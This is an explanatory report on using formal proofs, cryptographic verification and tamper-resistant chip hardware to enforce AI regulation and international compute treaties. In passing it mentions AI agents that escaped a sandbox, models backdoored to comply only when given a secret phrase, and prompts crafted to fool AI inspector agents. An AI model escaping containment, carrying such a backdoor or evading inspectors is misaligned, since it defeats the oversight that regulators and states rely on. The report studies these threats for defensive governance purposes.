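- *Access to the model's weights*, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. The proof would show that the access program releases them only to authorised users. Auditors would check who is on the list and why.
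- *The activity log.* The proof would show that nobody can change or delete an entry through the logging software. A data diode could carry the entries to a separate network without giving the model a route back in.
- *The computing meter.* The proof would be the scheduler's, with the same outside checks on the meter's readings.

The railway standard is the best model for the legal wording. A regulator would name the components and expect a proof for each, but allow a developer to use other evidence if it justified the choice in writing. Requiring proofs without exception would be premature, because developers can't yet verify all the software in a large data centre. Optional credit for proofs, as in aviation, would be too weak an incentive. Airbus adopted proofs because they saved it the cost of required tests, but the AI laws require few tests that a proof could replace.

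The regulator should also adopt DO-333's check for incomplete requirements and have someone other than the developer carry it out. Every update to a component would need a new proof, which is practical now that AI can do much of the work.

This mandate would have helped against the Hugging Face attack only if the proofs had covered the components that the agents exploited to escape their sandbox. OpenAI has concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and now also monitors its models and cuts its training clusters off from the internet.

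Containment also matters less once a company releases a model, because the public can then talk to it. A proof about the sandbox is no evidence that the model won't help a customer design a toxin. The company would have to show that separately in its safety case, with tests of the model and its safeguards. If it can't, the regulator should refuse the release, no matter how many components have proofs.

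## How could states use proofs to check an AI agreement?

States could use proofs to check a rival's records of its AI computing without seeing its models or data. Researchers can now prove what a large language model computed in answer to a prompt, and a few hundred such proofs would be enough to expose widespread false reporting. They can't yet do this for the training of a large model. Proofs also wouldn't reveal a data centre that a state had kept secret.

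### Behaviour and computing

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs in their guaranteed safe AI framework could help rivals cooperate. They argue that a proof certificate can show that a system meets a specification that every party can audit, so the parties need only minimal trust in one another. They compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified largely because each state could verify that the others weren't using nuclear work for military purposes.

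That history is evidence for verification in general, not for mathematical proofs, because nuclear inspectors count, measure and photograph physical things. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate states' reports and plan inspections.

The claim also combines two things a state might want a rival to prove. The first is that an AI system behaves within agreed limits, for example that it won't help anyone make a pathogen. The second is how the rival has used its computing, for example that no data centre has trained a model larger than the agreement allows.

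Most research on AI treaties is about computing power, partly because nobody can prove that a frontier model will behave safely. Rival states would also have to agree on a definition of harm and a world model, and each would suspect the other of drafting them to its own advantage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous AI, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case. They instead study limits on the computing power used for training, because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for the ideal to work.

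A proof about a model's behaviour is useful to a rival state only if that state knows which model is running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that much of the verification problem is the same for any rule. Inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a state used, and can then run the tests the agreement requires.

Advanced AI also needs specialised chips, which inspectors can count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They think states can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect little progress on verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons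 are mobile and armies won't let inspectors examine them.

### From declaration to inspection

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing, and inspectors from one want to check a data centre in the other, the host. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, designs a scheme for this situation in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The scheme assumes that both states have excellent hackers and that neither trusts the other's chips. Combined with the chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart recommend, it has six steps.

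1. *Declare the hardware.* The host lists its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave.
2. *Record the traffic.* Network taps, simple devices on the cables, copy everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The host stores the copies and writes a list of what each piece of traffic was, such as "answer to request 4,071 from model M".
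3. *Commit to the records.* The taps compute a *cryptographic hash* of each piece of traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Nobody can recover a large, unpredictable file from its hash, and nobody can practically find a second file with the same one.
4. *Select records at random.* Once they hold the hashes, the inspectors name the ones they want to check.
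5. *Check the selected records.* The host retrieves the original data, which must match the hashes. Then either a secure facility re-runs the work to see whether it gives the recorded output, or the host supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it does.
6. *Look for undeclared computing.* Inspectors search for work that the taps missed and for chips that the host never declared.

The third step must come before the fourth because a host that knew in advance which records the inspectors would choose could keep those accurate and falsify the rest. Once the inspectors have the hashes, any later change to a record would expose the host, because the record's hash would no longer match.

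The proof about the computing cap in the earlier example assumed that the scheduler's counter recorded all the work. This scheme is a way to test that kind of assumption when the operator may be lying. Harack and colleagues outline a similar scheme, with special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for confidential checks. Nobody has built and tested a complete system of either kind. Cankaya's paper is a working draft and includes a request for security experts to find its mistakes.

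### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false. A randomly chosen record is accurate with probability 1 − *f*, so *k* random records are all accurate with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If every check of a false record exposes it, the inspectors' chance of catching the host is

> 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 100 random checks have a 63 per cent chance of catching the host, 300 have a 95 per cent chance, and 1,000 are almost certain to succeed. In general, inspectors need about 3/*f* checks for a 95 per cent chance, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false. Three hundred checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million, so even methods that need a lot of resources per check may be practical.

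A secret training run would be fairly easy to catch this way, because it takes so much computing. If each record covers the same amount of work and the run uses a tenth of the data centre, 30 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding part of it. Likewise, if inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching a host each day, they have a 96 per cent chance of catching it within 30 days.

Rare violations are much harder to catch. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors check about 11,000 requests and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. That still allows for nearly five million violations a day, and someone designing a weapon might need only a few hundred requests. Random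 checks therefore suit limits on large-scale activity, such as training, much better than bans on particular uses.

The formula also applies only if checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If a check detects a false record only half the time, *f* is effectively halved, and the chance that 300 checks catch a host with 1 per cent false records falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

Checks can also fail when the host has done nothing wrong. If a hardware fault made one honest record in 10,000 fail, inspectors who checked 10,000 records a day would see about one such failure a day. If they treated every failure as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they dismissed them all, the host could pass off real cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya recommends measuring the rate of innocent failures before the agreement starts and deciding in advance what further access to its records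 the host must give when a check fails.

If the forbidden run is missing from the records altogether, *f* is 0 and the formula gives 1 − 1ᵏ = 0 for every *k*, so no amount of checking the records will find it.

### Re-running the work

Cankaya's preferred way to check a record is to repeat the computation. This is hard because AI chips round the results of their arithmetic, and the order of the operations affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. A language model does billions of such operations for each word, and a tiny difference can change that word and then every word after it.

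Inspectors could accept results that are close but not identical, but the host could then hide information in the small differences. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the host records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment while a model is answering users. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition in software on Qwen3 4B, a small model, though the speed would need to improve.

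Training would need one more kind of record, which the host could create by saving a snapshot of the model's weights at regular intervals and committing to the hash of each one. Inspectors would choose a snapshot at random, re-run the training from there to the next snapshot, and compare the results. This would take a small fraction of the computing used in the original run. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that a host might design code or data specifically to pass a partial re-run while concealing the work's purpose.

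The biggest political difficulty is agreeing on whose computers do the re-running. The host won't send its models to a rival, and the inspectors won't trust a result from the host's own computers. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, but admit this is "a tall order". Cankaya thinks rivals can never both trust one complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

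Cankaya's solution is a sealed room in the host's data centre containing three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third country. All three receive the same data and repeat the same work, and a result leaves the room only if all three agree. The result is as short as possible, perhaps just "no violation" and the hashes of the records checked. Glass splitters on the outgoing cable give the host a copy of everything that leaves, so it can check that none of its secrets are leaving.

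As a precedent, arms-control laboratories have built devices that measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead and show the inspector only a "go" or "no-go" light. But those devices perform one fixed test, while an AI checking room would have to run large, frequently updated software on the host's most valuable secrets. The rival's hardware would be in the room, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that hardware because the host would do all the computing itself.

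### Proving what a model computed

A host would first commit to its model's weights. For each selected record, it would prove that a model with those weights produces the recorded answer from the recorded prompt. Cankaya treats this as a second plan, to adopt if the technology matures, and bases the estimate of the computation needed on a 2024 system called zkLLM. That system took 803 seconds on one chip to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

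Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving the computation for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on a single chip, for about 6.4 cents. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. At that speed, one chip could produce the 300 proofs in the sampling example in less than eight hours, for about $19. If inspectors asked for proofs of one request in 10,000, the proofs would add about half a per cent to the host's computing bill.

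Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, because the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, which would take about 67 days at 300 proofs a day. Sable is therefore suitable for open models, whose weights are already public, but not for the secret models that a treaty would mostly cover.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. One chip handles about 111 tokens a second, or a 1,024-token stretch of text every nine seconds. By default, though, each proof confirms only the token that follows the stretch. FlashProve can also check a whole stored answer, but it uses a looser standard, and an answer that someone has cut short still passes.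 Its developers proved in Lean that the method is sound and reveals nothing about the weights, but they have only tested the software that carries it out, not proved it correct.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a large DeepSeek language model. The proofs stay the same length however large the model is.

These proofs are slow partly because they have to account for every intermediate value in the computation. One run of Qwen2.5-32B over 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion of these values, too many to hold in memory, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time. The prover also has to look up the values of functions such as exponentials in a table, because they don't reduce to simple algebra. The same run requires about 700 billion of these lookups.

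Fast proof systems also use arithmetic that wraps round, like the 64-bit counter that made the scheduler fail. In Sable, numbers return to zero at about 2.1 billion. A dishonest prover could exploit this by changing the computation in a way that leaves the wrapped result unchanged, so Sable has to prove that none of the relevant totals gets that high.

The last obstacle is rounding. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Solberg replaced the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and exact rounding rules. On one standard text, the new version's most likely next token matches the original model's 86 per cent of the time. It does nearly as well as the original on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, at least for two similar models. But the proof applies only to the whole-number version. A host that kept serving the original model could not prove what it ran, so it would have to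 switch its customers, and perhaps its army, to the whole-number version.

Inspectors could settle for evidence that takes less computation to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the prover commits to every value in the computation, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing takes a few milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model. But the revealed path includes some of the model's weights, so a host with a secret model would probably refuse to use the protocol.

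### Proving how a model was trained

An agreement to limit training needs proofs about training, which are much less developed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls them "substantially harder" because training is long and involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. Each step also takes more computation than answering a prompt. The model makes predictions, a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and then an *optimiser* adjusts the weights.

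Researchers have mostly proved something smaller than the full training of a large model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) collects results for small networks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only changes to an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs on a test, not the steps used to train it, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training".

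| What the proof covers | Size | Proving time | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step of a simple network | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second | *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* |
| One training step of VGG-11, an image classifier | Tiny beside a frontier model | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| One step of training an adapter | 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
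| A test of a finished language model | 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 131 seconds, added up from measurements of separate parts | Liang and colleagues |

These times come from different machines and methods, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that nobody is close to proving a whole frontier training run. Even for an image classifier, proving 100,000 training steps at 15 minutes each would take one machine almost three years. Liang and colleagues say that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques.

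Inspectors could reduce the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a random sample of training steps. Suppose researchers learned to prove a training step using 50 times the computation needed to perform it, roughly what Sable achieves for answering prompts. Inspectors could then choose 300 steps at random from a run of a million. The proofs would add 300 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.5 per cent, to the run's computation, and would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a host that had lied about 1 per cent of the steps. Nobody has proved even one training step for a frontier model, but proving a sample seems a more realistic goal than proving the entire run.

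The method Liang and colleagues describe could be useful sooner for a different rule, one that requires every model to pass a safety test before release. The host commits to the weights, the inspectors then choose the test questions, and the host proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Because the host can't change the model after seeing the questions, it can't train the model to pass that particular test. But the proof contains no information about how the host trained the model, so it can't show that the host respected a limit on training.

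### What stays secret and what stays unknown

Zero-knowledge proofs can hide what AI companies and armies most want to keep from rivals, including a model's weights, training data and users' prompts. They usually don't hide the model's architecture (the number and kind of layers), because the proof system has to be built around it. Cankaya notes that researchers have so far hidden the architecture only for a type of network used mainly on images. Some companies consider their architectures valuable secrets, so a host might still object.

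A proof about computing can't reveal intent. A valid proof that model M designed a certain protein doesn't show whether the customer wants it for a medicine or a weapon. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the selected records in the sealed room and flag forbidden uses. A host could in principle prove that an agreed inspector agent had read a record and found no violation. The inspectors would still depend on the agent's judgement, and the host would have an incentive to look for prompts that fool the agent.

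A proof also cannot show that a permitted training run is safe. A limit on computing is only a rough stand-in for a limit on danger, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which technical rules would achieve a policy's aims is a separate and difficult problem. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a run using the full 100 units allowed by a cap would produce a model that would have taken 800 units when the states signed the agreement. Every proof of compliance would still be valid, but the cap would allow models it was meant to prevent. The states would need to negotiate a procedure for lowering it.

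### Computing that nobody declared

A host might do forbidden work on chips that inspectors know about, or on chips that they don't.

For known chips, the main method is *compute accounting*. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify what the host did with 90 per cent of those hours, 720,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million chip-hours, so the inspectors can conclude that no such run happened there that month. But seven such data centres would together have enough unexplained hours, and companies are getting better at training one model across several sites. The inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country and over many months.

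Limits on the connections between chips would help, because an inspector can check a cable more easily than a computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Text passes easily through a slow link, so each group can still answer users' questions. But chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge quantities of numbers after every step, which is impractical over a slow link.

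The host might also try to get data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes jamming, filters and sensors to reduce any such leak to less than a few kilobits per second, which should be too slow for most large jobs. Inspectors could also fill all of a server's memory with random data and ask for random parts of it back within a strict time limit. A server secretly using some of its memory for something else could not answer in time.

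These methods don't work on undeclared data centres, which have no taps, hashes or records to select from. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show that it did something, but struggles to show that it did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave, keep track of each one, and treat any that go missing as a warning sign. This would work less well for the many chips that companies bought before the counting began.

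Inspectors would still need to search, and Wasil and colleagues discuss several methods, each of which a state could evade. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, unless its owner builds it underground or pumps the heat into a lake. Electricity records can reveal heavy use, but a state could put the chips inside a power station. Customs data can show unusual chip imports, but not chips that the state makes itself. Banks can report suspicious purchases, though a state could disguise these by using shell companies. A state would struggle to evade all of these methods at once, particularly for a project large enough to matter.

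People who work on a secret project may also report it. The United States pays whistleblowers who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. A similar scheme for AI could persuade an engineer to report a hidden data centre, although a government could try to stop its engineers from contacting anyone abroad.

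Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three are technical:

- security features inside AI chips;
- network taps;
- sensors that measure such things as a data centre's power use.

The other three depend on people:

- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

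The technical layers are probably easy to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress on them. Zero-knowledge proofs would strengthen only these layers. The human layers could begin with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The first agreement that states can verify is likely to depend mostly on counting chips, inspecting buildings and talking to people, with proofs taking over some of the record checks later.

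### AI that refuses to break a treaty

If AI systems do most of the work in a future AI programme, a state could run a secret project with very few human accomplices. Whistleblower schemes and interviews would then be much less useful. As a possible remedy, Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. Such a system is called *treaty-following AI*. It would, for example, refuse to plan an undeclared data centre.

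For a rival to relax its inspections because of such agents, the host would have to establish several things.

Nobody can prove that a frontier model really does refuse the requests it is supposed to refuse. With a protocol like the one Liang and colleagues propose, the rival could choose a thousand test requests and obtain proof of how the model scored on them. But a dishonest host could train the model to refuse everything except requests that contain a secret phrase, so passing all thousand tests would be very weak evidence that it refuses reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a developer can hide such a *backdoor* so well that finding it without the phrase is as hard as breaking a code.

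The rival must also check that the host uses only that model. A state that has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, which takes far less computing than the original training. Random checks would probably miss this retraining because it would be a rare event. The host could also keep an older model that was never trained to refuse, using a few hidden chips. So the rival would still need the whole system of taps, hashes and chip counts that treaty-following AI was supposed to supplement.

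A proof that an agent never knowingly helps to break the agreement prevents a breach only if the agent can recognise one. The host might ask one agent to design a cooling system, another to order electrical equipment and a third to write software for managing chips, and tell all three that the building is a hospital. None of them would have reason to refuse, so the agents could build the forbidden data centre even though the proof was valid.

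*Both states must mean the same thing by "breach".* Treaties often contain vague terms because the negotiators couldn't agree on clearer ones. An agent has to interpret these terms, and each state would prefer its own interpretation. A host would also worry that a rival with influence over the interpretation could shut down half the host's economy.

A more promising approach is to put the refusal outside the model. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock blocks any action that lacks a proof of compliance with a contract, and states could write some treaty clauses as contracts of that kind. For example:

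> No agent may transfer AI chips unless the shared register already lists each chip and its destination.

As with the computing cap, a developer could prove today that a small program enforces this clause, but the rival would also need evidence that the program is running and that agents cannot bypass it. Inspectors would then have to check the computing in the host's data centres, which they have some chance of doing, rather than predict what a neural network will do.

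For clauses too vague to formalise, the rival would depend on the model's own judgement. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably build treaty-following behaviour into present-day AI within a few years, but that doing so may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems. An agent's refusal would still be useful to inspectors, like a whistleblower's tip, if the agent could report it. But a rival would be unwise to give up any inspections because the host's agents had reported nothing.

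## Could AI chips refuse work that lacks a proof of compliance?

In principle, a small processor beside each AI chip could check proofs and block any job that arrived without a valid one. A simple rule, such as a limit on computation, wouldn't require a proof for each job, because a verified program could count the operations and stop the run at the limit. Protecting the hardware from physical tampering would be harder, because the chips would sit in buildings that belong to the people whose work they restrict. A determined state could probably break into the best protective enclosures now available.

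### From courts to hardware

A court can fine an operator for exceeding a legal limit on computing only after somebody notices the violation. Punishment after the fact works badly against a terrorist group that doesn't fear it or a state strong enough to resist it. For such cases, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware that can stop the forbidden work in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. ARIA commissioned the study, and Dalrymple and Ammann are among its authors.

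A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (flexHEG) has two main components. The *guarantee processor* is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in or out. The *secure enclosure* surrounds the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key the device uses to sign its reports, and it can also permanently disable the chip.

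The owner, a government or a group of states could configure these devices in several ways:

- *Verification only.* The device produces signed statements about its work, and the owner decides whether to send them to anyone. It blocks nothing, so punishing a breach is still up to courts or other states.
- *Binding commitment.* The owner locks the device into a rule for a fixed period, and others can confirm that the owner can't remove it.
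- *Enforced rules.* The device blocks any work that breaks rules set by whoever holds the signing keys.
- *Operating licence.* The device does certain work only with a signed, time-limited permit. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because an owner could block a "stop" signal but can't forge a new permit.

### One training job

Suppose the rules allow at most 100 units of computing for any one model and require a licence above 50. A developer wants to train a model with 60 units on 10,000 chips. The following sequence combines several options from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

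1. *The guarantee processor starts.* It checks the signatures on its software and rules, and confirms that the rules haven't expired. It also reads the enclosure's sensors, which is a measurement.
2. *The developer declares the job.* The declaration lists the mathematical operations, the data they use and the chips that will take part.
3. *The processor compares the declaration with the rules.* In the flexHEG design it analyses the declaration itself. Under a proof mandate, the developer would attach a formal proof that the declared job needs no more than 60 units, and the processor would check it here.
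4. *The processor looks for a licence.* It checks the regulator's signature and the expiry date. Without a valid licence, the job never starts.
5. *The chips form a group.* Each processor encrypts its output so that only the declared chips can read it. This relies on cryptographic keys.
6. *The job runs.* The processor counts operations and can compare the count with the chip's power use. It also repeats a small random sample of the calculations to confirm that the chip did what the developer declared. These are all measurements. If the job reaches the limit, the processor halts it.
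7. *The job ends.* The processor signs a certificate that the model took less than 100 units, without revealing the exact figure.

When chips exchange results, they can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each chip keep a list with an entry for every chip. When a chip receives another chip's list, it compares the two lists and keeps the higher figure for each entry. A's list then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the traffic in a large training run.

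A developer might also stop at 90 units, save the partly trained model, and feed it into a "new" job as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or had recorded its hash at least three months earlier. A developer who wanted to train a 1,000-unit model in 100-unit stages would then need more than two years. Small inputs would still get through, so the processor would have to keep a running total of them.

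The processor can enforce this limit without the formal proof in step 3. If the counting program is correct and the processor can halt the chip, no job can exceed 100 units, whatever its code does. A proof would mainly benefit the developer, who could be sure that the processor won't halt the job halfway through. For some models, nobody can list the operations in advance because the data determines which parts of the model run, so the processor would have to record the operations as they happen.

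Proofs about individual jobs would be more useful for rules that a counter can't enforce, such as a rule that one customer's data must never affect another customer's results. A proof about the program could rule out violations, which no single measurement would reveal.

### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want *provably compliant hardware*, which would run only proof-carrying code that meets the hardware's specifications. They compare its guarantees to the laws of physics, saying that software could no more break the rules than an engineer could build a perpetual motion machine. They would make the specifications stricter for riskier work, so a weather simulation might need only a trivial proof.

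FlexHEG is less demanding than Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal because it also accepts signatures and measurements, and its owner can set it up to block nothing. But Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG was much closer to theirs. The chips would automatically enforce agreed rules, using bug-free software and an enclosure that nobody could breach. They would never report to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were.

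Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple himself, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and many safety properties aren't defined precisely enough for it to check. Nobody could justify fully trusting hardware that had never been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and would need a register of chips and their owners. These objections apply equally to provably compliant hardware.

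The comparison with physics also goes too far. Petrie and Aarne think state-backed attackers could probably defeat today's best enclosures, whereas nobody can break the law of conservation of energy. They don't know how much an attack would cost per device, which matters a great deal because a secret training run would need thousands of altered chips.

### What formal proofs could cover

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider the firmware, the software and the guarantee processor's logic design particularly suitable for formal verification, and physical defences much less suitable.

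| Part | What a proof could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-checking program | It permits only jobs that meet the formal rules | The rules cover what people care about |
| Operation counter | The total includes every chip that contributed | Each chip's own count is accurate |
| Update program | It installs only updates with enough valid signatures | The signers have kept their keys secret |
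| Processor's logic design | The circuit carries out each instruction correctly | The factory built that circuit |
| Enclosure and sensors | Very little | The enclosure detects real attacks |

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip, which makes proofs about it more realistic. Its designers could also publish the whole design without giving away the AI chip's trade secrets.

Engineers have to rely on testing by skilled attackers to assess the enclosure's security. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure also has to let air or liquid through while keeping everything else out. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but a single break-in would expose many chips.

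If the agreement only requires verification, the enclosure only has to leave visible evidence of tampering, not prevent it. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras for this purpose. Inspectors might miss tampering with a few chips, but they would probably notice if it affected most of a data centre. If the chips must enforce the rules, the enclosure needs to be much stronger, because a state that had decided to break the agreement openly wouldn't care about leaving evidence.

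### Who holds the keys

Rules for AI would need frequent changes, and whoever can sign an update controls every chip that accepts it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor should require signatures from *k* of *n* named parties. The main requirement is easy to specify:

> The processor installs an update only if at least *k* different authorised parties have signed that exact update.

The word "different" matters because a program that counted signatures without checking who made them would let one state sign three times. Testing with honest updates would never reveal this mistake, but anyone trying to prove that the program meets the specification would find it.

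Suppose five states share control of updates and three signatures are enough to approve one. Any three states could then impose a rule on the other two. Requiring all five signatures would prevent this, but any one state could then block an urgent correction. The parties could set different thresholds for different changes. Three signatures might be enough to move the computing limit within an agreed range, while rewriting the rules might take four. An update that changes who is allowed to sign should require all five, because if three were enough, three states could remove the other two.

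Petrie and colleagues also want devices to stop working unless their owners install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version with a known flaw. But a state with a veto over updates could then shut down every chip in the scheme within three months by refusing to sign any.

One remedy is a *baseline ruleset*, which the device falls back on when its main rules expire. It might always allow small groups of chips to operate, and allow models that the parties have permanently approved. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a diplomatic dispute. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a mistake in it might last as long as the chips. A model that looked harmless when the parties approved it might also turn out to be dangerous.

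The most serious objection to enforced rules is that they could give one authority control over most of the world's advanced computing. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the potential for abuse but reply that several major states would have to approve each rule. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect states from one another better than it would protect citizens, because governments that disagree about much else might all want to stop their critics from using AI.

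A formal restriction on future rules, such as "no update may make the device report its owner's identity", could help. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible at first. Engineers would need a formal language for rules, an exact definition of "report", and a permanent layer of software that was correct from the start. Even then, the governments that make the rules might not agree to limit themselves. Verification-only devices avoid most of this problem because they give nobody a new way to switch chips off.

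Signatures also protect a system only if the signers keep their keys secure. Tegmark and Omohundro write that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

### Hardware from a rival

The country that designs or makes the devices could plant a hidden flaw in them. It might use the flaw to spy on other countries' work, disable their chips or escape the rules itself. Aarne and Petrie point out that people have long suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. A similar weakness in an enclosure might be harder to spot, because the design of physical defences is less mature than cryptography.

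One reply is to design the devices openly and jointly, with each side justifying every choice to the other's experts. A flaw is harder to hide if its designer has to explain why it is needed. Inspectors would then compare a random sample of finished chips with the published design, which would destroy the sampled chips. The two sides could also use chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. These have a more uniform structure, so unexpected changes are easier to see.

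Sampling works only if a scan can reveal the alteration, and Cankaya doubts that it always can. Formal proof can't settle this disagreement, because a sabotaged chip would not follow even a perfect design.

If rival blocs can't agree on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would work only when the processors' outputs matched. A flaw planted by one bloc would cause a mismatch instead of a secret breach. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost. They would also put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to get through both.

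Using two processors makes cheating harder, but it also makes sabotage easier, because either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A device with three processors could follow the majority, provided that two of the three makers were honest.

The blocs could also build enclosures for each other's chips. Each would have a strong reason to make an enclosure that the other couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend that rival blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because the builder could hide a way to shut them down.

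The devices also need a trustworthy list of one another's public keys, or a fake device could join a group of real ones. The manufacturer usually supplies this list now. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that anyone could compare the lists.

### Older chips and false alarms

Chips made before the scheme started would have no guarantee processor. Engineers could add one to some of them by replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers. Amazon already replaces Nvidia's cards with its own in some of its machines. A replacement card could encrypt traffic and observe how chips work together, but an attacker could separate it from the AI chip more easily than a processor built into the chip itself. Baker and colleagues warn that operators may have to replace some insecure chips entirely.

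Aarne and Petrie propose registering the remaining older chips and watching for secret stockpiles. Petrie and colleagues accept that some people will always have unregulated computing power, so flexHEGs could govern only the models that need the most computing power. Even then, a developer could train several models separately, each within the computing limit, and combine them into a more capable system, which the chips could not easily detect. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than one large model, and suggest lowering the limit to account for combined models.

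The hardware could also stop lawful work by mistake. If a country had 100,000 enclosures and each gave a false alarm once in a hundred years, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a year, nearly three a day. If every alarm destroyed a chip, companies and any army that depended on the chips would object strongly. Permanent destruction therefore makes sense only for agreements that have to survive open defection. In other cases, the device could erase its keys and wait for an inspector.

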